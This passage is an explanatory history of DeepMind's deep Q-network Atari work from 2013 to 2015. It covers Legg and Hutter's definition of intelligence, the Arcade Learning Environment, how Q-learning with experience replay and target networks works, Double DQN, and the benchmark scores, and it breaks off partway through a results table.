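# DeepMind's Atari Deep Q-Networks and the Promise of One General Learning Agent, 2013–2015

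## What was DeepMind trying to build, and why did it use Atari games?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a computer program that learns to play video games from the picture on the screen and the score. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, introduced it at the end of 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described training it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), published in *Nature* in February 2015, extended the work to 49 games, with the same network design and learning procedure for each. The researchers wrote that they had set out to create a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of skills, which they called "a central goal of general artificial intelligence".

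Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to develop algorithms that could at least match human cognitive ability at typical tasks, which Legg called artificial general intelligence. Atari was the manageable first step toward that goal. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a professional game designer before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In Fast Company's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), he described games as a "microcosm" of something important in real life that people can practise many times over. By his account, it took months to win a single point at Pong. Two years after Google bought the company, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that beating games was "fun and exciting", but that DeepMind cared about them as a testbed for its algorithms and for how far those algorithms would scale.

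### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent receives a screen image and sends back a joystick action. It then receives the next image and a reward, which in the Atari work is the change in the game score. Nobody tells the agent what a ball is, or that moving left would have been better than moving right.

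The reward also tends to come late. The ball takes time to travel from the paddle to the bricks, so the points arrive well after the movement that earned them, and the agent has to work out which of its many recent actions deserves the credit. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that in some Atari games the feedback on an action may come thousands of time steps later. Agents also usually give distant rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

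The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. To find a good one, it has to try actions whose results it does not know, and each time it gives up the reward it could have had from an action it already knows to be decent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks with it. The other spends 80 rounds experimenting, earning 0.2 on average, and discovers a way to earn 1.0. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second overtakes the first only around round 640, so whether the experimenting was worthwhile depends on how long the game lasts. A common compromise is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random a small fraction of the time.

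### Learning from pixels

Before DeepMind's work, most successful applications of reinforcement learning to images or speech relied on features that people designed by hand, such as "there is a red object in this part of the screen". The program learned only how much weight to give each feature and added up the weighted results, an approach known as linear function approximation. The quality of its features limits how well such a system can perform, and people have to design new ones for each new kind of problem.

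A neural network can learn its own features. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Training compares the network's output with a target and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It slides a small patch of weights, called a filter, across the picture and measures how strongly the picture matches it at each position. A filter that detects an edge in one corner therefore works in every other corner too, and the network needs far fewer weights than one that links every unit to every pixel. Further layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, building up from simple patterns to whole objects.

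These ideas date from the 1980s and before, but for a long time their results were disappointing. Opinion shifted in 2012 because of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe their entry in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their original paper with a new prologue. They entered a variant of a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Its five best guesses missed the correct label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to the prologue, most vision researchers had assumed that a vision system needed careful hand design and that examples alone would never be enough.

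An Atari screen is far simpler than a photograph, so after 2012 it was reasonable to hope that a network could learn to interpret it. But each ImageNet photograph was labeled with the right answer, while a game provides only a score, often some time after the actions that earned it.

### A definition of general intelligence

Legg brought with him an idea of what would make a game-playing program general, which he had worked out with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychology and other fields and found some recurring elements. An individual deals with an environment that it cannot fully know in advance, and it succeeds or fails at some goal there. They summarized these elements as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In an earlier paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial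 Agents*, they had written that the definition also describes "what we want to achieve in machines", which made it a research target. *Nature*'s DQN paper, which Legg co-wrote, cites the 2007 article for the "central goal" quoted above.

Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (observations, rewards, its own actions) and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
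- μ is an environment, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward. Breakout is one environment and chess is another. The goal needs no separate symbol, because the environment decides what earns reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
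- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments have unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 as the next.

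The formula gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none anywhere else. The formula gives a higher score to a crude learner that just keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation, because that learner can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. On this view, a program that plays dozens of games passably is more interesting than one that plays a single game brilliantly.

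*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the formula's appeal to Occam's razor. That is a serious problem for the formula but much less of one for DeepMind, whose Atari experiments did not weight games by simplicity. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that the one-sentence definition combines two separate things, skill at particular tasks and the capacity to adapt to tasks not known beforehand. High scores on many video games are direct evidence only of skill. The formula also gives no credit for carrying a skill from one game to the next, because each environment begins with an empty history.

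### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the main drawback of their measure, which is that no program can compute K for every environment. Nobody can therefore calculate an agent's universal intelligence, and any practical test has to use a finite sample of environments. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, added that the formula ignores computing time, so an agent needing centuries per move could score as well as a fast one. They proposed drawing a large random sample of games from a specially designed description language and giving each agent a fixed time budget. They doubted that any single game was a good measure, and answered "well, no" to researchers' earlier argument that progress on chess would yield insights useful for real-world problems.

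In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) took a more practical approach and used existing games. Their Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software built around an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console. It gives a learning program the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and accepts any of 18 joystick actions. It also reads the score and detects when the game has ended. Every game has the same interface, so a researcher can swap one for another without rewriting the agent. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, and a modern computer can emulate it at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times its normal speed. That speed matters a lot for a method that learns by playing an enormous number of games.

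The researchers wanted test environments that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party. The last requirement explains the appeal of old commercial cartridges. People who build their own test problems can easily build ones that suit their own methods, and the researchers observed that the domains in existing AI competitions mostly came from the research community and reflected its current interests. Many of those competitions also gave the agent information such as the position of each object, whereas Atari games supply pixels. The designers of the Atari cartridges were trying to entertain people, and their games are full of quirks that no researcher would have thought to include. In research versions of Pong, for example, the paddle obeys simple mechanics, but predicting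 it exactly in the Atari version requires knowing the player's last 18 actions.

This does not remove bias entirely. The games all suit human eyes and reflexes and run on the same small machine, so a few dozen of them cover very little of "all computable environments". But Marc Bellemare and colleagues thought that the formal measures, including one that Legg had developed with their co-author Joel Veness, needed much more work before they could be as practical as a large set of human-made games. Bellemare and Veness were both later co-authors of the 2015 DQN paper.

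The team also proposed that researchers tune a method on a few training games and then run it, ideally once, on games not used for tuning, so that they don't overestimate how well it generalizes. The team used five games for tuning and picked 50 test games at random from 123 that met its conditions. One of its own methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

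Their benchmark results give a fair picture of the field before DQN. Five learning agents, all with hand-designed features and linear functions, did better than trivial strategies such as holding down one button in 40 of 55 games. No single agent did well on all of them. Here are the scores for the five games that the authors chose to highlight:

| Game | Best learning agent | Best trivial strategy | Human beginner | Search using the emulator |
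|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 650 | 620 | 290,700 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 451 | 156 | 5,132 |
| Boxing | 44 | −1 | −2 | 100 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 712 | 6,087 | 12,860 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 2 | 820 | 22,610 |

The beginner had never played an Atari game before and played each one five times, so the scores in that column are easy to beat. The scores in the last column come from a program that used the emulator to try out moves before choosing one, which took about 15 seconds per decision. They show how few of the available points the agents that learned from experience were getting.

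### What had stopped earlier attempts

Neural networks had already been combined with reinforcement learning, with one famous success. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Its network estimated the likely outcome of each position it could move to, and the program picked the move with the best estimate. After every move, training shifted the earlier estimates toward the newest one, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. Given only the raw board, the network learned across 200,000 games to play about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from records of expert play. Adding that program's hand-made features produced TD-Gammon, and a late version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

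TD-Gammon's method did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and according to Mnih and colleagues in 2013, many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro had already given reasons to suspect this. The dice push the learner into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program playing itself at a game without chance can keep repeating a narrow range of them. The dice also help bring every game to an end, even between players who move at random, so the learner always gets its final reward. And a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, and a network learns such smooth relationships easily.

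Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this suspicion by replacing Tesauro's learning method with a much simpler one. They made small random changes to a network's weights, had the altered copy play the original, and moved the weights slightly toward the copy whenever it won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. It was much weaker than TD-Gammon, and Pollack and Blair granted that Tesauro's method gave some advantage. But because such a simple method worked at all, much of TD-Gammon's success was probably due to self-play and the nature of backgammon.

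The other obstacle was mathematical. Q-learning, the method DeepMind would adopt, estimates each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent can expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Researchers had shown by 1997 that these estimates can grow without limit when a neural network produces them, partly because every update to the network also shifts the targets it is training toward. Most of the field turned to linear functions, which had better convergence guarantees. Martin Riedmiller, later a co-author of both DQN papers, published a stable method for neural networks in 2005, called neural fitted Q-iteration. But it retrained its network from scratch over hundreds of iterations, and Mnih and colleagues judged in 2015 that this made it too inefficient for networks of the size they wanted to use.

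## How does a deep Q-network learn a game from pixels and score?

A deep Q-network takes in the last few screens of a game and estimates, for each joystick action, the points that will follow if the agent takes it. To play, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. To learn, it compares each estimate with what happened next and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. This is Q-learning with a neural network, which earlier researchers had found could become unstable. The 2015 agent added a few fairly simple techniques that kept it stable enough to learn.

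### From the screen to the network

A full Atari frame of 210 by 160 pixels is a lot to process many times a second, so Mnih and colleagues (2015) reduced it. They first merged each frame with the one before it, keeping the higher value for every pixel. The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects only on even frames and others only on odd ones. A program that looks only at even frames would miss the objects drawn on odd ones. On a 1970s television, the screen's glow faded slowly enough to hide the flicker, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

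Next they threw away the colour, kept the brightness, and shrank the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. Finally they stacked the last four pictures, which makes 28,224 numbers. The stacking matters because a single picture of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Four pictures still leave out a lot, such as anything that has gone off the screen. In principle the agent's situation is the whole history of the game so far, which the four pictures only approximate.

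The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, about 15 times a second, and repeats it on the frames in between. This is called frame skipping. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping frames lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. The stack holds the four frames that the agent saw, not four consecutive ones, so it covers about a fifth of a second of play.

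Skipping frames can also hide objects from the agent. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues found that the lasers in Space Invaders blinked so that an agent looking at every fourth frame never saw them. They used every third frame for that game, the only setting they changed between their seven games. The 2015 agent skipped frames at the same rate in all 49 games.

The stack of pictures then goes through the network:

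| Layer | What it contains | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, moved 4 pixels at a time | 32 grids of 20 by 20 |
| Second convolutional | 64 filters of 4 by 4, moved 2 steps at a time | 64 grids of 9 by 9 |
| Third convolutional | 64 filters of 3 by 3, moved 1 step at a time | 64 grids of 7 by 7 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each linked to all 3,136 numbers in those grids | 512 numbers |
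| Output | One unit per joystick action | 4 to 18 numbers, depending on the game |

After every layer except the last, a rectifier replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has about 1.7 million weights, roughly a thirty-fifth as many as the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. About 95% of the 1.7 million feed into the 512 units.

Some earlier designs took both the screen and an action as input and returned one value, so they had to run the network once per action. A deep Q-network has one output for each action, so a single run gives all the values. The agent is given the number of actions a game allows but not what each one does, so it has to learn, for example, that its third action moves the paddle left.

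### The Q-value and the Bellman equation

The number at each output is an estimate of that action's Q-value, which is a discounted total of future rewards. The discounted total from time t onwards, also called the return, is:

R(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at time t and γ is the discount factor, which Mnih and colleagues set to 0.99 per decision. A point one second away (15 decisions) then counts as 0.86, and one ten seconds away as 0.22. The true Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the highest average return that any policy can achieve after seeing situation s and taking action a.

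In Pong, while the ball was on its way to the trained agent's paddle, the network estimated the value of every action at about 0.7. There was still time to correct any movement, and the agent usually won the point. As the ball got close, the value of "up" stayed high but the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have missed the ball and lost a point.

To learn these values the agent uses the fact that each one depends on the next. Everything in the return after the first reward is itself a return that starts one decision later, multiplied once by γ:

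R(t) = r(t) + γ R(t+1)

Now suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r, and finds itself in a new situation s′. If it acts well from there, it will pick the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and that Q-value is the return it can expect. So the value of the original action must be the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, and E is the average over random outcomes. Only the true Q-values satisfy this equation, called the Bellman equation, for every state and action. An agent can therefore start with arbitrary guesses and keep adjusting them until the two sides agree.

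For a small problem, the agent can learn these values with a table that has one entry for every pair of situation and action. After each step, it moves the entry for that pair slightly toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the system independently in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, note that this method is certain to reach the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and gradually makes smaller adjustments. An Atari game has far too many situations for such a table. The console's 128 bytes of memory alone can take 2^1024 different settings, a number with more than 300 digits. A network has to estimate the values instead, including those for screens it has never been shown.

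### One update, with numbers

Training the network means reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. For DQN, the loss is the average squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

- θ stands for the weights of the network that is in training.
- θ⁻ stands for the weights of an older copy of the same network.
- r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) is the target.
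- Q(s, a; θ) is the prediction, the network's current estimate for the action that the agent took.

Suppose the agent moves the paddle in Breakout and the ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1. The older copy's highest estimate for the next screen is 2.0, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the network predicted 2.5, the error is 0.48 and its square is about 0.23. Training works out how much each weight contributed to the 2.5 and changes all of them slightly to move the prediction toward 2.98. The change is only partial because another try in a similar situation might turn out differently.

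Training corrects only the output for the action the agent took, because the results of the other actions are unknown. If the game ended after that action, the target is just the reward, since there is no next screen. Mnih and colleagues also limited the effect of large errors. Beyond an error of 1 in either direction, the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically, so a larger error changes the weights no more than an error of 1 would.

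Only the reward of 1 in the target comes from the game. The 2.0 is an estimate by the same kind of network, and learning an estimate from another estimate is known as bootstrapping. This is how the agent works out which past actions deserve credit. At first, only the decision just before a brick breaks gains in value, because its target contains a real reward. Once its value has risen to about 1, it raises the target for the decision before that to 0.99, which raises the one before. After enough updates, the brick adds about 0.86 to the value of a paddle movement made a full second earlier.

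### Keeping the training stable

A change to the network's weights, unlike a change to one entry in a table, alters the estimates for many screens at once. That is why the network can cope with screens it has never met, and it is also why training can go wrong. Mnih and colleagues named three causes of the instability in 2015:

- Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order gets the same lesson over and over and may lose what it learned elsewhere.
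- Small changes to the estimates can change which action looks best, and with it the screens the agent goes on to meet. If "left" looks best, most of the new training examples come from the left-hand side of the screen. If "right" then edges ahead, the examples switch sides, and the network may never settle.
- The targets depend on the network too, so they move whenever it does.

Experience replay deals with the near-identical screens and reduces the effect of sudden changes in the agent's behaviour. After every decision the agent stores the stack of pictures, the action, the reward, the next stack and whether the game ended. It keeps the latest million of these moments, about 18 hours of play. For each update it draws 32 of them at random, so a single batch may mix moments played hours apart. Since the batch reflects many past versions of the agent's behaviour, a sudden change in that behaviour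 shifts the training data only gradually. Replay also lets the agent learn from each moment more than once. It makes one update for every four decisions, so it uses each stored moment about eight times on average before discarding it. Long-Ji Lin had combined replay with reinforcement learning for robots in the early 1990s.

Replay also explains the choice of Q-learning. Many of the stored moments come from older versions of the agent, which made choices the current version would not make. Replay therefore needs a method that can learn from those choices, which researchers call off-policy learning. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in replay, which is that the memory treats important and unimportant moments alike and always overwrites the oldest first.

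The target network, the older copy in the loss, deals with the moving targets. Without it, the network in training would supply its own targets. In the Breakout example, the screens before and after the brick breaks look almost the same, so raising the estimate for one probably raises it for the other. If the prediction rises by 0.48, from 2.5 to 2.98, the best next value might also rise by 0.48, from 2.0 to 2.48. The target then becomes 1 + 0.99 × 2.48 = 3.46, and the prediction is again 0.48 too low. If nothing else corrected it, repeated updates on this one brick would raise the estimate to about 50.

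With a frozen copy, the target stays at 2.98 while the network catches up. The agent then replaces the copy with the current network and repeats the process. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) kept DQN's settings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* and replaced the copy every 10,000 decisions, or about 11 minutes of play. Freezing delays the feedback loop without breaking it, which gives the other training examples time to correct a runaway estimate.

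No theory guaranteed that this would be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN has all three parts of what the textbook authors Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad: estimating values with a function instead of a table, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning. Together they can make the values grow without limit. DQN still learned many games, but Roderick and colleagues found that its performance rises and falls during training. An agent that averaged over 400 points at Breakout might average around 200 after much more training.

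The agent's score can fall even as its value estimates improve, partly because the score depends on which action the network ranks highest. In an example from Roderick and colleagues, the true values of two actions are 2 and 3, and the network estimates 0 and 1. Both estimates are far off, but the agent picks the right action. After more training, the estimates are 2 and 1, which are closer to the true values overall, but the agent now picks the wrong action. In Breakout, the values of many choices are nearly this close, because any bounce will break a brick and the direction of the ball only matters later. DeepMind tested the agent at regular intervals and kept the version that scored best, so the published agents are the best versions from training runs in which scores rose and fell.

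Replay and the frozen copy were good engineering for their time, but Q-learning can work without them. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) describes a version that uses neither. It rescales the signals inside the network and plays many copies of a game in parallel, which provides a varied mix of examples, as replay did. It matches much more complex successors to DQN on Atari and can train up to 50 times faster than the original DQN.

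### Exploration, clipped rewards and lost lives

During training, DQN uses epsilon-greedy exploration. Epsilon, the share of random actions, starts at 1.0, so the agent's first moves are all random. It falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million decisions, about 2% of the training, and then stays there, which means one or two random moves every second. Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon to 0.05 for testing. Random moves are enough to score in a game like Breakout, but not in games where the first reward takes a long series of correct actions.

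Scores also vary widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth up to 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger errors and larger changes to the weights, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high or too low for another. DeepMind therefore clipped rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, but used the real score to test the agent.

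DeepMind's researchers said at the time that clipping rewards could hurt performance, since the agent cannot tell a big reward from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examined how clipping affects behaviour. An agent with clipped rewards gets no more for eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man than for eating a pellet, so in effect it maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method that learns the scale of each game's values during training, and the new agent actively hunted ghosts and scored higher.

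The results in other games were mixed. In Time Pilot, the agent without clipping learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent with clipping ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but scored more over a long game. Across 57 games, the new method did at least as well as clipping in 32, and the median score barely changed.

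Reward clipping mostly works on Atari because, in most of these games, scoring often is a good way to score a lot. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore regarded it as built-in knowledge about the games, which would not carry over to other problems. Even on Atari, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) lists Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

In games with several lives, the agent's training used the number of lives remaining as well as pixels and score. The emulator reports this number, and Mnih and colleagues treated the loss of a life as the end of the game during training. The target for that moment then contains no future reward, so the agent learns as if losing a life forfeits all later points. They listed the life count among the agent's prior knowledge but said little about its effect. Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without it. In Seaquest,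 where the player steers a submarine, the agent with the life signal did much better throughout training. In Breakout it learned faster, but the other agent had roughly caught up by the middle of training, though its scores were more erratic. Machado and colleagues recommended dropping the signal, partly because a general agent should use as little game-specific information as possible.

### The whole procedure

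Put together, the 2015 agent learns a game like this:

1. Create a network with random weights, a frozen copy of it, and an empty memory with room for a million moments.
2. Play at random for 50,000 decisions, nearly an hour of game time, to put some varied experience into the memory.
3. Look at the last four processed pictures. With probability epsilon choose a random action, and otherwise choose the action with the highest output.
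4. Hold that action for four frames, then record the clipped reward and the new picture.
5. Store the moment in the memory, overwriting the oldest one if the memory is full.
6. After every fourth decision, draw 32 random moments from the memory. Use the frozen copy to calculate a target for each, and adjust the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the targets.
7. After every 10,000 decisions, replace the frozen copy with the current network.
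8. Go back to step 3, and stop after 50 million decisions.

Training on each game lasted 50 million decisions, which correspond to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. For the next game, the researchers transferred nothing and trained a new network from scratch.

The 2013 agent followed the same outline, with the same replay memory, batches of 32 and the same schedule for epsilon. It differed in these respects:

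| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2, with 16 and 32 filters | 3, with 32, 64 and 64 filters |
| Fully connected units | 256 | 512 |
| Weights, approximately | 0.7 million | 1.7 million |
| Training per game | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |
| Where the targets come from | The network in training | A frozen copy |

The training figures come from the papers. The 2015 figure counts only the frames on which the agent made a decision, and the 2013 figure seems to do the same. The most interesting difference is that the 2013 agent had no target network. Mnih and colleagues reported that year that their estimates did not diverge in any of the seven games, so replay alone was enough to get a working agent. In 2015 they switched off individual components on five of the 49 games to test what each contributed.

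### Double DQN

DQN's estimates were also too high, a flaw that replay and the frozen copy did not fix. Later in 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues explained why and showed how a small change to the target could reduce the overestimation.

The trouble comes from the maximum in the Bellman equation. The agent does not have the true values of the next actions. It has estimates, some too high and some too low, and picking the highest one favours those that are too high. Suppose there are four actions in the next situation and all of them are really worth 2.0:

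| Action | True value | Frozen copy's estimate | Current network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Right | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Fire | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Stay still | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The frozen copy's estimates are right on average, but DQN takes the highest, 2.3. With a reward of 1, the target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.3 = 3.28, when it should be 2.98.

The size of the bias can be calculated in a simple case, where the errors are random and spread evenly between −1 and 1. If m random points fall on a line, the highest lies on average m/(m+1) of the way along it. The line from −1 to 1 has length 2, so the highest error is on average −1 + 2m/(m+1), or (m−1)/(m+1). The maximum is therefore too high by an average of a third of a point with two actions, 0.6 with four, and about 0.9 with all 18 joystick actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that, whatever the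 source of the errors, the maximum is too high whenever the estimates are right on average but not all correct.

Bootstrapping makes the overestimation worse, because an inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous decision. An excess of 0.3 at every step would add up to an error of about 30 over a long chain of decisions. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so this error does harm only if some values rise more than others. In practice they do, and the agent starts to prefer some actions just because their values are more inflated.

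Double DQN separates two jobs that the maximum does at once, which are choosing the best next action and estimating its value. The network in training chooses the action, and the frozen copy supplies the value:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a_best; θ⁻), where a_best is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

In the example, the current network gives "left" the highest value, 2.2. The frozen copy gives it 1.7, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.7 = 2.68, which is too low this time. But if the two networks make unrelated errors, then when one overestimates an action's value, the other is as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it, and the errors cancel out over many updates.

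The idea behind Double DQN goes back to a method van Hasselt published in 2010 for learning with tables. To find out whether DQN needed it, he and his colleagues compared the network's estimates with the discounted rewards the trained agent went on to collect. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose sharply during training while the scores fell. Double DQN learned much more steadily in those games, which suggested that the instability there came from overestimation rather than from the general difficulty of combining Q-learning with a neural network.

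Scores also improved. On a scale where random play is 0% and DeepMind's human tester is 100%, the median across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, with settings tuned for the original DQN. The change did not help in every game. Centipede's score, for example, fell from 63% to 21%.

The fix is also only partial, because the frozen copy is an earlier version of the same network and tends to share its mistakes. Right after each copy the two are identical, so Double DQN is briefly the same as ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues got better results after copying a third as often and making other adjustments. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) returned to the 2010 idea, training two sets of values on separate samples and using each to evaluate actions chosen with the other. The resulting agent overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57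 games.

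## What did the 2013 and 2015 experiments find?

In 2013 DQN outscored earlier learning programs on all seven games it played, and a human player on three. In 2015 it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, DeepMind's threshold for human level, on 29 of 49 games. Researchers who retrained the agent years later got a similar count. The comparison with people is less reliable, because it depends on who the human was, how long each game lasted and where it began.

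### Seven games in 2013

Mnih and colleagues trained their first agent on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They let it play each game for a fixed number of steps, with 5% of its moves random, and averaged its scores. The human score for each game was an expert player's median after about two hours of play. The earlier learning agents had help that DQN did not, because their designers removed the background from the picture and treated each of the console's 128 colours separately. In many Atari games, separating the colours comes close to labelling every kind of object.

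| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning agent | DQN | Human player | DQN, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

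The last column uses the human-normalized scale that the team adopted in 2015:

human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, DQN scored 166.8 points more than random play and the human scored 29.8 more, so DQN's margin over random play was about 560% of the human's. In Q*bert, DQN scored 1,795 more than random play and the human 18,743 more, so DQN's margin was about 10% of the human's. Subtracting the random score matters most in a game like Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The human lost by 3 points on average, so dividing DQN's score of 20 by −3 would be meaningless.

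DQN scored far higher than the human in Breakout and Pong, where a player mostly has to put a paddle in the right place at the right time. It scored far lower in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the games' need for a strategy that extends over long time scales. They described its Beam Rider score, a little over half the human's, as "close to human performance".

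Mnih and colleagues claimed to beat all previous approaches on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where DQN's best score was 1,075, compared with 1,720 for HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks instead of training one. The version of HyperNEAT that scored 1,720 relied on a hand-made detector that identified the type and position of every object on the screen. It also made the same moves every time, so it could find a sequence that exploited a flaw in a game and repeat it. Mnih and colleagues thought such strategies were unlikely to work under small random disturbances.

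### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues tested the agent on the 49 games for which results from earlier methods had been published. They chose the agent's settings with an informal search on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, then used the same settings for the other 44 games. The trained agent played each game 30 times, for up to five minutes at a time. The professional tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds under the same time limit. The tester used the same emulator with the sound off and could not pause, save or reload.

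Mnih and colleagues had the random player choose a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button, because a program pressing buttons at random 60 times a second can get scores that no person could get that way. They also tested random play at 60 times a second, which changed DQN's percentage by more than 5% in only six games, all of which DQN was winning easily.

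DQN did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, and it reached 75% of the tester's score on 29. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from DeepMind, list the percentages for all 49. By their figures, DQN beat the tester outright on 23 games and scored less than a tenth as much on five. Here is a selection, from the top of the range to the bottom:

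| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 94% |
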